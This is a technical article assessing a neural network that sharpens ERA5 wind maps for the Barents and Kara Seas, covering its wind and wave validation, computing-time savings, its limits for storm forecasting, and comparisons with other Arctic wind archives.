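The simplest is compromise. The network starts from ERA5 and usually makes only part of the correction needed to reach WRF, so its wind often lies somewhere between the two. If ERA5 is too weak and WRF too strong, a value in between is better than either. For a wind exactly halfway between them, the mean squared error is:

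M = (E² + W²)/2 − D²/4

Here E and W are the RMSEs of ERA5 and WRF, and D is the root mean square difference between the two datasets. For given E and W, the more the datasets disagree, the lower the error of their average. With the errors at Karmakuly, the average would have an RMSE of about 5.5 m/s if the two sets of errors were uncorrelated. If the errors tended to have opposite signs, with a correlation of −0.25, the RMSE would be about 4.8 m/s, almost exactly the network's result. The network does not simply average its input with WRF, but the calculation shows that a compromise between the two could be enough to explain its result.

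The correlations fit this explanation. WRF followed changes in the wind better than ERA5 but had a larger RMSE, so its main error was probably in the wind's strength rather than its timing. WRF generally produces much stronger boras than ERA5, so it may well have overestimated the wind at Karmakuly. The network's tendency to weaken peaks may have helped in this case.

Training can also cancel some of WRF's random errors. If WRF puts a band of strong wind too far north on some days and too far south on others, the network learns the average response to a given ERA5 map. Systematic errors don't cancel, so the network learns them.

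The third possibility is that ERA5, which supplies the network's large-scale weather, was more accurate that week than the Global Forecast System, which supplies WRF's. The average bias of each dataset at each station would help to separate these explanations, but the paper gives biases only for waves.

### From wind to waves

The wave test uses WAVEWATCH III, a model that calculates how wind raises waves and how the waves then travel. It does not follow individual waves. At each grid point, it keeps account of how much energy belongs to waves of each frequency and direction. Myslenkov and Platonov, who used the same model, divided the energy among 36 frequencies and 36 directions, or 1,296 combinations. In simplified form, the model solves this equation for each one:

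∂N/∂t + ∇·(cN) = (S_wind + S_exchange + S_loss)/σ

N is the wave action (energy divided by the frequency σ), and c is the speed at which the energy travels. The left side describes how action changes over time and moves across the sea. On the right, S_wind is the energy added by the wind, S_exchange is the energy transferred between waves of different lengths, which allows short waves to grow into long ones, and S_loss is the energy lost to breaking waves and friction with the seabed.

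The main result is the significant wave height, roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves. In a sea that has had time to develop fully, it grows approximately with the square of the wind speed, so winds that are 10% too weak produce waves about 19% too low.

Rezvov and colleagues ran the model on the same 6 km grid with winds from interpolated ERA5, from WRF and from the network. This tests the strength of the winds over a wide area better than their fine detail, because waves gain energy from the wind over many hours and long distances. According to Myslenkov and Platonov, the total wind energy over areas about 50 to 100 km across matters most for waves. They recommended global reanalysis winds for the open sea and regional models for the coast.

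The measurements came from two acoustic Doppler current profilers, which sit on the seabed and send sound pulses upwards along several slanted beams. Small particles in the water reflect the sound, and their movement changes its pitch, so the instrument can measure how fast the water is moving. Higher waves push the water back and forth more strongly. Many profilers also track the height of the surface directly by timing its echo. Software converts these signals into a significant wave height.

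### Two wave instruments in autumn 2020

The first profiler recorded waves from 18 October to 11 December 2020, and the second from 18 to 31 October. Both measured every 10 minutes, while the wave model's output was hourly. A negative bias means the modelled waves were too low on average. The RMSE without bias is √(RMSE² − bias²), the error left after subtracting the bias from every modelled height.

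| Instrument | Wave height score | ERA5 winds | WRF winds | Network winds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | RMSE (m) | 0.465 | 0.399 | 0.417 |
| | Bias (m) | −0.361 | −0.268 | −0.298 |
| | RMSE without bias (m) | 0.293 | 0.296 | 0.292 |
| | Correlation | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.882 |
| Second | RMSE (m) | 0.272 | 0.319 | 0.311 |
| | Bias (m) | −0.176 | −0.198 | −0.203 |
| | RMSE without bias (m) | 0.207 | 0.250 | 0.236 |
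| | Correlation | 0.835 | 0.792 | 0.816 |

At the first instrument, the network's winds lowered the RMSE of wave height by 10% compared with ERA5's, and WRF's lowered it by 14%. The improvement came entirely from a smaller bias, and with the bias removed, the three errors are practically equal. The finer winds therefore raised the average wave height closer to the measured average but did not reproduce the changes in height noticeably better. Adding a few centimetres to every wave height from the ERA5 run would have reduced the error by the same amount.

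At the second instrument, ERA5's winds gave the best result on every score. RMSE was 14% higher than ERA5's with the network's winds and 17% higher with WRF's. Rezvov and colleagues emphasised that the errors with network and WRF winds differ by no more than 5%. This is correct for both instruments, but at the second it means that the network did almost as badly against ERA5 as WRF did.

The paper gives 95% confidence intervals for these scores. At the first instrument, the intervals for the three RMSEs do not overlap. At the second, ERA5's interval (0.249 to 0.293 m) slightly overlaps the network's (0.286 to 0.334 m). The intervals for the first instrument are probably too narrow. They are about as wide as they would be if the nearly 8,000 ten-minute measurements were independent, but high waves last for hours or days, so neighbouring measurements are almost the same.

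With all three sets of winds, the modelled waves were too low at both instruments. Weak winds could be the cause, but an error common to all three runs could also come from the wave model. The paper does not mention whether swell, the long waves that travel in from distant storms, could enter the model at the edges of the region. Myslenkov and Platonov avoided this problem by including the northern Atlantic in their wave grid. The formula for the energy that waves take from the wind also matters. *Influence of Novaya Zemlya Bora on Sea Waves* (Shestakova, Myslenkov and Kuznetsova, 2020) compared three such formulas in WAVEWATCH III. Depending on the formula, the bias for a bora in 2009 ranged from 0.10 to 0.73 m and the RMSE from 0.62 to 1.10 m. The choice of winds made much less difference in the Arctic network's test, though the waves in the bora may also have been higher.

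The network was not trained on the wave measurements, but its training data did include 2020, so its close agreement with WRF would probably be weaker in a year outside that data. The comparison with ERA5 was also biased in the network's favour, so ERA5's better result at the second instrument matters more.

### Is it "particularly good" at squalls and waves?

In the published results, the network's winds improved the modelled waves at one of two instruments and made them worse at the other. This does not support TASS's claim in June 2026 that the network was "particularly good" at predicting squall winds and wave heights in the Barents Sea.

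The errors are also ordinary for this part of the Arctic. When Myslenkov and Platonov compared their modelled waves with about 7,500 satellite measurements from the Kara Sea, their best RMSE was 0.405 m. Earlier work they cited, which used winds from a global reanalysis, had RMSEs of about 0.31 to 0.39 m. The network's RMSEs were 0.417 and 0.311 m. The comparison is rough because these studies cover different places and periods. Rezvov and colleagues gave no separate score for high waves, which are the ones a warning would be about.

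There is even less evidence for squalls. A squall is a sudden increase in wind that lasts minutes, and the network produces one map an hour with no variable for gusts. The closest published result is the lower error at Karmakuly during the bora.

In December 2025, TASS reported that the researchers compared the network's output for 2022 and 2023 with "real data" as well as with WRF and ERA5. The only measurements from those years in the paper and slides are the station winds from three days in February 2022.

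### What a stronger test would use

The largest gap in the measurements is over the open sea. Lebedev, Kostianoy and colleagues (2025) noted in *Wave Climate of the Barents Sea Based on Satellite Altimetry Data* that the weather stations around the Barents Sea leave an area of about 1,000 by 1,000 km without any wave measurements. Polar lows form over this kind of open water, and a coastal station may never record them.

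Satellite scatterometers could fill much of the gap for wind. These radars estimate wind speed and direction from the ripples that wind raises on the water, in strips hundreds of kilometres wide. Their measurements are typically 12 to 25 km apart, coarser than the network's grid, but they could show whether a polar low is in the right place and roughly how strong it is. The test would need to allow for ERA5's use of scatterometer winds, which would tilt the comparison somewhat in its favour. In *Review No. 2*, the reviewer asked why the manuscript did not mention satellite measurements of wind. The authors deleted the passage in question and added no satellite comparison.

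Satellite altimeters measure wave height directly below their path. Lebedev and colleagues combined more than five million such measurements of the Barents Sea from 1991 to 2021 and put their accuracy at about 10%. Myslenkov, Platonov and colleagues had already used satellite wave heights to check a wave model of the Barents Sea for January 2010, driven by winds from a reanalysis, WRF and another regional model.

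Satellites cannot replace on-site instruments. Slides by Suslov, Krinitskiy and colleagues list low accuracy in storms as a weakness of satellite wave measurements, while buoys are accurate but each cover only one location. Myslenkov and Platonov discarded altimeter data from within 12 km of the coast or the ice edge, which would exclude the water where a bora is often strongest. A good test would therefore combine satellite data with measurements from as many coastal stations as possible and from buoys such as the Shirshov Institute's, which researchers placed in the north-eastern Barents Sea in 2024.

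It would also need several winters, with separate scores for strong winds and high waves. The team would not have to run WRF again, because the network takes only ERA5 maps as input and the measurements would serve as the reference. The team's data end in December 2023, and ERA5 already covers two full winters since then, 2024/25 and 2025/26.

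## How much computing does it save?

The network could produce winds for two more six-month winters in about 10 minutes, while WRF would need about 10 hours. The published speed claims are based on this 60-fold difference, which leaves out the time spent training the network and running WRF to produce the training data.

### Where the factor of 60 comes from

| Task | Measured speed | Total |
|---|---|---|
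| Training the network | 6.5 minutes per epoch | 16.25 hours for 150 epochs |
| Running the network | 1.5 hours for nine years of winds | 10 minutes per year |
| Running WRF | 100 seconds per simulated day | 10.1 hours per year |

Rezvov and colleagues rounded the training time for 150 epochs up to "about 17 hours". Each further 50 epochs would add about 5.4 hours.

WRF takes 100 seconds to simulate one day, and the network takes less than two. WRF is slower because it must simulate the day in short steps, each starting from the result of the one before. A common rule for WRF is a step of about 6 seconds per kilometre of grid spacing, which on this grid means 36-second steps, or 2,400 a day. At every step, WRF calculates the state of the air at many heights. The network calculates only the 24 hourly maps, each in one pass.

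The network could probably run faster still. It processed 61,368 maps in 6.5 minutes during training, or about 157 per second, but only about 15 per second in use. Training requires more calculation per map because the software also has to calculate changes to the weights. If both figures come from the same processor, most of the 1.5 hours probably went on other tasks, such as reading and writing files. At the training speed, the network would process all nine years in less than 10 minutes.

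### Fifty, sixty or hundreds

The body of the paper gives a 60-fold speed-up, while the Russian abstract gives 50 and the conclusion "more than 50". The lower figure probably comes from an earlier draft, since the second reviewer questioned a 50-fold speed-up before the team added the detailed timings. In December 2025, TASS used both "about 50" and "more than 50". The times TASS reported in June 2026 again give a ratio of 60, although Ferra.ru's subheading says "hundreds".

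According to the English abstract, which also appears on the journal's website, the network "outperforms bilinear interpolation by 50 times in terms of speed". This is a more serious mistake. The process can't be faster than interpolation, because it starts by interpolating the ERA5 data that the network takes as input. Interpolation also takes very little computing, with four multiplications and three additions for each value. The intended comparison, given in the Russian abstract, is with high-resolution physical modelling.

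### What the reviewer objected to

In the second round of *Review No. 2*, on 23 June 2025, the reviewer called the comparison of running times incorrect because the authors had not stated in the manuscript what computers they used. The reviewer added that the 50-fold figure depended on the amount of computing power. Two days later, the authors replied with a new passage giving the timings above and the number of processor cores used for WRF (256).

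They chose 256 cores because WRF ran fastest with that number. Adding more didn't help, probably because the grid is too small. Divided among 256 cores, its 58,800 points leave each core a patch of about 15 by 15 points, a quarter of which lie on the patch's edge. Neighbouring cores have to exchange edge values at every step, so with smaller patches they would spend a larger share of their time exchanging data.

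This choice was fair to WRF. With 64 cores, a simulated year would take up to 40 hours, and the team could have reported a ratio of up to 240 for the same network. However, the limit of 256 cores applies to one continuous run. An institute with 2,560 cores could simulate ten separate years at the same time, producing a decade of winds in little more than 10 hours. The network can be divided among several processors just as easily, because it treats each hour separately.

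The reply answered only half of the objection. The paper mentions a "graphics coprocessor" (GPU), a chip that performs many simple calculations at once, but does not name the model, and GPUs differ greatly in speed. If the GPU limited the network's speed, using a GPU half as fast would reduce the ratio to 30. The paper also does not identify the type of processor core used for WRF, so another group could not check the ratio on similar equipment.

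The savings in energy and money can also differ from the saving in time. The team published no measurements of energy use, but suppose, using invented figures, that the 256 cores draw 2 kW and the computer with the GPU draws 0.5 kW. A year of winds would then take about 20 kWh with WRF and 0.08 kWh with the network, a ratio of more than 240. If both drew the same power, the ratio would be about 60. The financial cost depends on what equipment an institute already owns. An institute with a computing cluster but no GPU might have to buy or rent equipment to run the network, while it would pay for little more than electricity to run WRF.

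### The WRF runs behind the network

Rezvov and colleagues reported that training the network and running it for 2015 to 2023 took about 18.5 hours, which they described as more than four times faster than WRF. By their figures, WRF would need about 91 hours, so the ratio is nearly five.

But this comparison leaves out the time WRF needs to produce the network's training data. At the speed in the timing test, the seven training years would take WRF about 71 hours. WRF simulated all nine years, because the team also needed its output for validation and testing. For the period in the paper, then, the network saved no computing time and added 18.5 hours to WRF's 91.

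Any saving has to come from other years. Let A be the hours WRF needs to produce the training data and T the hours needed for training. For each further year of winds, WRF takes w hours and the network takes n. The network has paid for itself after N further years, where:

N = (A + T) / (w − n)

Here w is 10.14 and n is 0.17, so each further year saves almost 10 hours. If the WRF archive already exists, A is zero and only the 17 hours of training count, so the network breaks even after 1.7 years of winds. If someone has to produce the seven years of WRF output only to train the network, the initial computing time is 88 hours and the break-even point is 8.8 years. Including the WRF runs for validation and testing raises the break-even point to about 11 years.

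The team also trained three versions of the network, each at about 6.5 minutes per epoch. If an archive already exists, counting all three moves the break-even point from 1.7 to about 5 years. Developers usually train many more versions than they publish, but the paper does not report the total.

The 8.8-year figure is too pessimistic because it leaves out the value of the WRF output after training. Those seven years of output are a detailed wind record that any group studying a longer period would use. The next table compares the computing time of two options for such a group if it starts without an archive: running WRF for the whole period, or running WRF for seven years, training the network once and using the network for the remaining years.

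| Years of winds needed | WRF only (hours) | WRF for seven years, then the network (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 91 | 88 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 203 | 90 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 406 | 94 | 4.3 |
| 80 | 811 | 100 | 8.1 |

Even for 80 years, the whole project would be about eight times faster, far short of 60. The MIPT team already has the archive, so the real saving for its further work in the Barents and Kara Seas is close to the ratio of 60. The table gives a better estimate for a group that wants the same kind of network for another sea.

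### What WRF produces in its ten hours

WRF simulates the atmosphere in three dimensions, up to roughly 20 km. Its results include temperature, humidity, cloud, rain, snow and vertical motion as well as wind. The chosen version of the network is useful only for wind, at 10 m and at 850 hPa.

The comparison between 10 minutes and 10 hours is reasonable for someone running a wave model like the one in the team's test. Such a model needs little more than the surface wind, and WRF cannot save time by calculating only that wind, because it depends on the air above. Someone studying snowfall in polar lows, or the depth of the cold air that feeds them, would still need WRF or another physical model.

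### Eighty years of winds, or many versions of one day

The most obvious use for a fast method is processing a long archive. The network could process all eight decades of ERA5 in about 13 hours, whereas WRF would have to run continuously for 34 days on 256 cores. That is long but feasible for a research institute. WRF would also need different driving data for the early decades, because the Global Forecast System did not exist then.

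A record of that length would be valuable because engineers often design offshore structures for winds expected only once in 50 or 100 years, and nine years of data are too few to estimate them. But the network matches WRF least well for the rarest and strongest winds. Its training data cover 2015 to 2021, when the Barents Sea had much less ice than in the mid-twentieth century, so its corrections may be less suitable for earlier decades. ERA5 is also less certain for the years before satellite observations became common. The team could check the method by running WRF for one year in the 1980s, which would take about 10 hours.

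Another use is an ensemble, a set of simulations of the same period with slightly different starting data. The spread between them indicates how uncertain the result is. For 50 versions of one day, WRF would take 83 minutes on 256 cores and the network about 80 seconds, if another model had already supplied 50 sets of coarse maps of past weather or a forecast.

The network's ensemble would contain less information, though. In WRF, small initial differences can grow into storms of different strengths in different places. The network always gives the same output for the same input, so all the variety must come from the coarse maps. Its training also favours smooth winds, so its 50 maps would probably be too similar in their small details and make the position of a polar low look more certain than it is.

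The team has not reported a long archive or an ensemble in the paper or in the slides by Rezvov and Krinitskiy, and TASS mentioned neither.

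## Could it give warning of a storm?

The published network cannot warn of a storm by itself, because it does not calculate how the weather will change. To produce tomorrow's winds, it would need tomorrow's coarse map from a forecast model. Rezvov and colleagues did not report testing it with forecast maps.

### Reconstruction and forecast

A forecast starts from the present state of the atmosphere and calculates a later one. The network's formula has no step forward in time. With the hour t written in, it is:

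y*(t) = x(t) + f(x(t), θ)

The network's input and output describe the same hour, so it produces a more detailed estimate of conditions for an hour that already has a coarse map. WRF can produce either a hindcast, using analyses of past weather at the edges of its region, or a forecast, using a global forecast at those edges.

The paper blurs the distinction in places. It calls its wave test a "prognostic experiment", although the test used winds from autumn 2020 to model waves in the same weeks. In their slides, Rezvov and Krinitskiy gave the more modest aim of making high-resolution modelling of surface wind more efficient.

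ERA5 also arrives too late for a warning. The newest preliminary data have a five-day delay, even through the automatic delivery to paying users that began in September 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The final version takes two to three months, according to an ECMWF fact sheet. A polar low that formed on a Monday would probably be gone by Tuesday, but the network couldn't process its ERA5 maps until Saturday.

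Those maps can also reflect measurements taken several hours later, because ECMWF fits its model to all the observations in a 12-hour window together. Forecasts can't include later measurements, so the network would probably score worse with forecasts than it did in the published tests.

### A 24-hour storm forecast, step by step

Suppose a forecaster at noon on Monday wants to know whether a ship in the Barents Sea will meet a storm at noon on Tuesday. A global model would forecast the weather at coarse resolution, the network would add finer detail to the wind forecast, a wave model would calculate the sea state, and the forecaster would decide whether to issue a warning.

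The global model needs a good estimate of Monday's weather, which is hard to get in the Arctic. *Additional Arctic observations improve weather and sea-ice forecasts* says that forecasts for the Northern Sea Route are very uncertain partly because there are few observations over the Arctic Ocean. Extra observations improved the estimate from which the forecasts start. Polar lows are especially difficult to forecast because they typically last only about 20 hours. One that strikes on Tuesday usually doesn't exist on Monday, so the model has to form it in the right place at the right time. Collecting the observations and running the model also takes several hours, which shortens the notice the ship receives.

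The network would then sharpen the 24 hourly maps in less than two seconds. If the global model had put the storm 100 km too far east, the network would most likely leave it there and add detail around the wrong position. The strongest winds on the sharpened maps would probably be too weak, as they were in the vortex test. The storm's strength could also jump from one hourly map to the next, making it harder to tell when the storm would peak.

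The network's speed is a small advantage for storm warnings. WRF can simulate the same day in only 100 seconds on 256 cores, so the network would save about a minute and a half in a process that takes hours. Its speed matters more to a port or shipping company without such a computer.

Errors in the wind data carry through to the wave model's output. Errors from earlier hours matter too, because waves take time to grow. The model also needs data on the waves already present on Monday, the swell entering the region and the position of the ice edge. An error in any of these would affect Tuesday's forecast wave height even if the wind data were perfect.

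Errors in the predicted wind can lead to a missed warning. In an invented example, the real wind is 20 m/s and the waves are 5 m high. The global forecast gives 14 m/s and the network raises this to 17 m/s, which halves the error but leaves the wind 15% too weak. Wave height is roughly proportional to the square of wind speed, so the forecast waves are 3.6 m high, 28% too low. A forecaster who issues warnings at 4 m would not issue one. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 m would catch this storm but also cause more false alarms.

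### Why forecast maps are harder for the network

The main technical obstacle is that the network learned to correct ERA5, and a forecast has different errors. Let x be the ERA5 map for Tuesday noon, which nobody has on Monday, and z the forecast for that hour:

z = x + b + e

Here b is the forecast's systematic difference from ERA5, and e is the error particular to that day, including any misplaced storm. The network would produce z + f(z, θ). If its correction stayed about the same as for x, the result would contain both b and e. The error e generally grows with lead time, the interval between the start of the forecast and the hour it describes.

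A better global forecast could make the network's result worse. ECMWF's main global forecast has had a grid of about 9 km since 2016, much finer than ERA5's. In the earlier invented example of a bora, the network added 4.4 m/s to ERA5's wind, and WRF had 15.8 m/s. If a finer forecast already had 13 m/s and the network added the same amount, the result would be 17.4 m/s, which is too strong. Averaging the forecast onto ERA5's grid first would reduce the problem but discard detail the global model had calculated from the physics.

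Using forecasts from the Global Forecast System (GFS) as input would create another mismatch. WRF followed the large-scale weather in GFS, so the network has probably learned to correct for some of the systematic difference between ERA5 and GFS. It would apply that correction to GFS forecasts too, although they don't need it.

The network could sharpen and perhaps strengthen a storm already in the global forecast, but it has little basis for adding one that the forecast missed. A map of cold air over warm water may show that a polar low could form, but not where. A network trained on squared error would then tend to predict slightly stronger wind over a wide area instead of a distinct storm.

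The bora is a more promising case because the mountains determine where it blows. If the global forecast has the right east wind and cold air over the Kara Sea, the network can put the strong wind on the correct slope. It did something similar in February 2022, when it produced a bora that ERA5 largely lacked. But if the forecast brought the east wind six hours late, the network's bora would also be late.

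### Retraining, bias correction and ensembles

The most direct remedy is to retrain the network on old forecasts. For each hour from 2015 to 2021, the team could pair a 24-hour forecast with the WRF map it already has, so the network would learn the errors typical of that lead time. Forecasts for 6, 24 and 72 hours ahead would need separate networks, or one network that receives the lead time as an extra input. Because weather centres change their models every year or so, old forecasts have different errors from new ones. But many centres rerun their current model for past dates, and those reruns would give more consistent training data.

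In *Review No. 2*, the authors expected networks to learn the relation between other pairs of coarse and fine fields too. They have not published a test with forecasts. Retraining one version should take about 17 hours on the same equipment, so computing time is unlikely to be the main difficulty.

A South Korean system for sea ice shows that this kind of training can work. Jeong (2026), in *북극해 '복병' 바다얼음, 30일 앞서 예측한다*, described IceNest, which forecasts Arctic ice up to 30 days ahead. Several AI models first produce a forecast on a 25 km grid, and a diffusion model then corrects it on a 6.25 km grid. The researchers trained the diffusion model on the difference between detailed satellite observations and the coarse forecasts. Like the MIPT network, it learned a correction, but it used forecast maps as input and observations as the target.

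The researchers tested IceNest on data from 2020 to 2023 that they had not used in training. For simulated voyages between the Bering and Norwegian Seas, its average error for the first navigable day was 4.5 days, compared with 10.75 for a British seasonal forecasting system. Sea ice usually changes much more slowly than a polar low, so this result is only limited evidence for storm forecasts.

Retraining cannot remove the uncertainty in a storm's position. A network trained to minimize squared error scores best when it shows small features at a fraction of their full strength equal to their correlation with the true ones. If that correlation fell from 0.8 in a 6-hour forecast to 0.4 in a 48-hour forecast, the network would learn to show small features at 80% and 40% of full strength, so its warnings of equally strong storms would be weaker at longer lead times.

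A simpler remedy is to correct the bias first. The team could calculate the average difference between old forecasts and ERA5 for each season and lead time, then subtract it from new forecasts, leaving the network unchanged. This would remove much of b but none of e. *ИИ научил прогнозы погоды заглядывать на месяц вперед* (Vladimir Gubailovsky, 2026) describes a more advanced form of bias correction, which researchers from Microsoft, MIT and ECMWF applied to both physical and neural models, noticeably improving forecasts for three to four weeks ahead. For a storm tomorrow, though, errors in position and timing probably matter more than the average bias.

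An ensemble would show the remaining uncertainty. If 10 of 50 sharpened forecasts had winds above 20 m/s at a port, the estimated probability would be 20%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points from the number of forecasts alone. With the same proportion of 1,000 forecasts, the standard error would be just over 1 point. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext, an AI model that forecasts directly, can produce up to 1,000 scenarios for one storm, according to *Google DeepMind научился предсказывать опасные ураганы на сутки раньше* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

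A probability lets users weigh the cost of a false alarm against that of a missed storm. If waiting in port costs $100,000 and sailing into the storm would cost $1 million, waiting is worthwhile when the probability of a storm exceeds 10%. But the probability has to be reliable, and the network tends to underestimate the strongest winds, which would make it too low. The ensemble's spread also has to match the real uncertainty. Bertino, Blockley and colleagues noted in *Sea Ice modelling* that Arctic observations are insufficient to estimate the scale and size of errors in atmospheric reanalyses, which makes a realistic spread harder to design.

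### How Russia forecasts Arctic weather

Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, relies on physical models. Its technical report for 2015 to the World Meteorological Organization listed a global model with a grid of about 32 km and forecasts up to 10 days ahead, a 14-member ensemble, and a 2.2 km version of the regional model COSMO-Ru. Roshydromet has probably updated these systems since. Rivin, Nikitin and colleagues (2018) experimented with different configurations of COSMO for Arctic forecasts in *Numerical Weather Prediction for Arctic Region*.

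Roshydromet's Arctic and Antarctic Research Institute produces the ice forecasts. In March 2026 it issued its long-range forecast for June to August, the first half of the shipping season. Its staff have also begun using AI to monitor ice along the Northern Sea Route, as Viktor Danilov (2026) reported in the newspaper *Sankt-Peterburgskie Vedomosti*.

Chione, a newer service, is closer to the chain in the ship example. The Moscow technical university Skoltech (2025) and the Shirshov Institute presented it in November 2025. Chione forecasts weather, ocean conditions and the concentration, thickness and drift of ice up to 72 hours ahead. It combines WRF for the atmosphere, WAVEWATCH III for waves and NEMO for the ocean, with the SI3 component for sea ice. In such a system, an error in WRF's wind affects both the waves and the ice, because wind is one of the main forces that move ice.

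Chione uses physical models to simulate how the weather changes, and AI supports them by helping to combine observations with the models, speeding up the calculations and adding detail. Skoltech intends the service for shipping and oil companies, ports and emergency centres, which can use it through a website, connect it to their own software or install it on their own computers. About ten people received test access at the launch. Skoltech's account of the launch gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how well Chione forecasts storms.

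The two projects are linked through Vladimir Vanovskiy, who presented Chione's forecasting method and had worked with Krinitskiy on correcting WRF forecasts. The MIPT network could in principle replace WRF where Chione needs only wind, but this would save little time. At the speed in the team's timing test, WRF would produce a 72-hour forecast for the Barents and Kara Seas in five minutes. Running an ensemble of many forecasts would be a better reason to include the network.

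### What an operational service would need

As of early December 2026, nothing public indicates that the MIPT network runs in an operational service. In December 2025, TASS said more accurate predictions of extreme weather would come "in the future". By June 2026, it was reporting that the network could be used for storm warnings, but it did not name a service or user.

Before relying on the network, a weather service would need to test it on several winters of old forecasts, separately for each lead time. The test should compare the network's output with the unsharpened global forecast and with a WRF forecast from the same starting data. Without these comparisons, a good result might be due entirely to the global model.

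The service would also need to count the storms it warned of, the storms it missed and its false warnings. If 25 boras occurred in a year and the system warned of 20, it would have detected 80%. If it also issued 10 false warnings, a third of its 30 warnings would have been false. A year or two could give a useful first estimate for boras, but polar lows are so rare that the test would need many winters or a larger region.

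In regular use, the system would have to run several times a day, even when input data arrived late or incomplete. Its operators would need a backup forecast and would have to retest the network whenever the global model changed. The team has not published a plan for meeting these requirements.

MIPT has the means to continue the work. In November 2026 it opened an Institute of Arctic Technologies, whose subjects include monitoring and transport (CNews, 2026, *МФТИ открыл Институт арктических технологий*). Krinitskiy's group also develops networks that forecast. In *Comparing Direct and Autoregressive Neural Forecasting Strategies*, Borisov, Krinitskiy and colleagues worked on predicting conditions in the Black Sea, for which users want forecasts 30 to 60 days ahead.

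### Uses that need no forecast

A delay of five days, or even three months, hardly matters for many other uses. Engineers designing a port or an oil platform could use a long archive of the network's winds, and the waves modelled from them, after checking the archive's strongest storms against measurements.

Wind power companies also use past weather to choose sites. The software company EMD International says in *More recent ERA5-based data now available in windPRO online data* that ERA5 is a key source for its wind-energy data. Higher-resolution wind data could help to compare sites along a mountainous coast. However, the power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed, so underestimating the speed by 10% underestimates the available power by 27%. The network gives the wind at 10 m and at about 1.5 km, so a developer would need another method to estimate the wind at the height of a large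 turbine's hub, which is often around 100 m.

Researchers can also use the network to study past storms. Diansky, Panasenkova and Fomin (2019) used a Russian forecasting system for the western Arctic seas to reconstruct an intense polar cyclone over the Barents Sea in January 1975 and study how the upper layer of the sea responded. ERA5 covers that month, so the network could produce winds at 6 km resolution for the same storm. Scientists could also use such winds to study how icebergs drifted. Vedomosti (2026) reported in *Ученые в РФ впервые создали цифровой архив гидрометеорологических данных* that a new Russian archive of weather and ocean data is already used for this.

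## How does it compare with other ways of getting detailed Arctic weather?

Other sources of detailed winds for the Barents and Kara Seas include archives from regional physical models, other learned downscaling methods, corrected WRF output, and AI models that forecast the weather directly. No published test compares all of these with the MIPT network on the same measurements. Most of their error figures come from different regions and use different reference data, so a smaller error does not mean a better system.

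### Archives from physical models

Three long archives already cover all or part of the network's area. For comparison, the last row gives the WRF run that the network was trained on.

| Archive | Grid | Period | Area | Use of observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian wind and wave hindcast | 10–11 km | 1957–2002 | North, Norwegian and Barents Seas | only through the ERA-40 reanalysis |
| COSMO-CLM Russian Arctic hindcast | about 12 km | 1980–2016 | northern Atlantic, Barents, Kara and Laptev Seas | only through the ERA-Interim reanalysis |
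| CARRA2 reanalysis | 2.5 km | 1986–2025 | whole Arctic | direct |
| WRF run behind the network | 6 km | 2015–2023 | Barents and Kara Seas | only through the Global Forecast System analyses |

The Norwegian archive is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how easily a fine-grid simulation can miss a polar low. Reistad, Breivik and colleagues (2011), in *A high-resolution hindcast of wind and waves for The North Sea*, used a regional physical model to downscale ERA-40, which had a grid of about 125 km. The mean absolute error of the finer winds was 17% lower than ERA-40's at 22 weather stations. Compared with satellite winds over the open sea, the RMSE fell from 2.32 to 2.08 m/s, and an average underestimate of 0.77 m/s almost disappeared.

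The team also checked three polar lows with measured winds of 23 to 26 m/s. ERA-40 contained none of their low-pressure centres. The regional model began to form all three, with winds up to 6 m/s stronger than ERA-40's, but none completed its life cycle. The team had simulated the 45 years as a series of nine-hour runs, each starting from a blend of ERA-40 and the previous run, and the lows almost vanished at every restart. The WRF run behind the MIPT network should avoid this problem because it let small storms develop freely.

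Platonov and colleagues used the COSMO-CLM hindcast to study wind trends. It has hourly data for about a hundred variables and takes up about 120 terabytes. Anyone can download a smaller version with the main surface variables, including wind, every three hours for most of the period. The hindcast extends further east than the MIPT network. It also covers four times as many years as the WRF run, so it is better suited to studying long-term change. Its main weakness is that it underestimates the strongest winds.

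CARRA2 is the second version of the Arctic reanalysis from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. The archive covers four full decades, according to ECMWF's *CARRA2 full historical period from 1986 to 2025 now available*. A regional physical model, HARMONIE-AROME, fills the gaps between observations, as the global model does in ERA5. The archive has an analysis every three hours, with hourly forecasts in between. ECMWF lists more local observations and a better description of the surface among CARRA2's advantages over ERA5. Novaya Zemlya spans about 40 CARRA2 grid cells, more than twice as many as in WRF.

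The CARRA2 archive weakens the case for using the MIPT network to study past winds. For the years since 1986, CARRA2 has a finer grid, many more variables and direct input from observations, and users don't have to run anything. The network could still add detail to ERA5 maps from earlier decades. It could also provide detailed winds for recent weeks sooner, because preliminary ERA5 data arrive after five days, while the monthly CARRA2 updates planned from 2027 will lag by two to three months.

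CARRA2's finer grid doesn't prove that its winds are more accurate near Novaya Zemlya. In *Value of the Copernicus Arctic Regional Reanalysis (CARRA)*, Køltzow, Schyberg and colleagues evaluated the first version against measurements from Svalbard and from northern Norway, Sweden and Finland, all well west of the archipelago. A simple comparison would apply Koshkina's method for finding boras to the 2023 output of CARRA2, WRF and the network.

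### Other networks that sharpen wind maps

The MIPT network's basic design dates back at least to 2020, when Höhlein and colleagues compared four convolutional networks for increasing the resolution of wind maps at 100 m above the ground. Their own design, DeepRU, was a U-Net with residual connections. It reproduced weather-dependent wind structures that the other methods missed, and it took less than 10 milliseconds per map.

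They also tested a linear regression, which calculates each fine-grid value as a weighted sum of coarse ones. This is a stronger baseline than interpolation because it can learn, for example, that the wind on a certain slope is usually 20% stronger than in the coarse data. Rezvov and colleagues compared their network only with interpolation. Benestad (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Downscaling Global Climate Model Future Projections*, criticised AI studies for choosing "straw man" methods as baselines instead of the best available alternative. His objection concerns future climate but applies equally to past winds.

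Benestad also argued that methods trained to reproduce individual days tend towards the average and miss extremes. He prefers to predict statistics directly, such as how often each wind speed occurs. This could suit an engineer who needs only the strongest wind expected in 50 years at one port. It would not replace the MIPT network for wave modelling, which needs a wind map for every hour.

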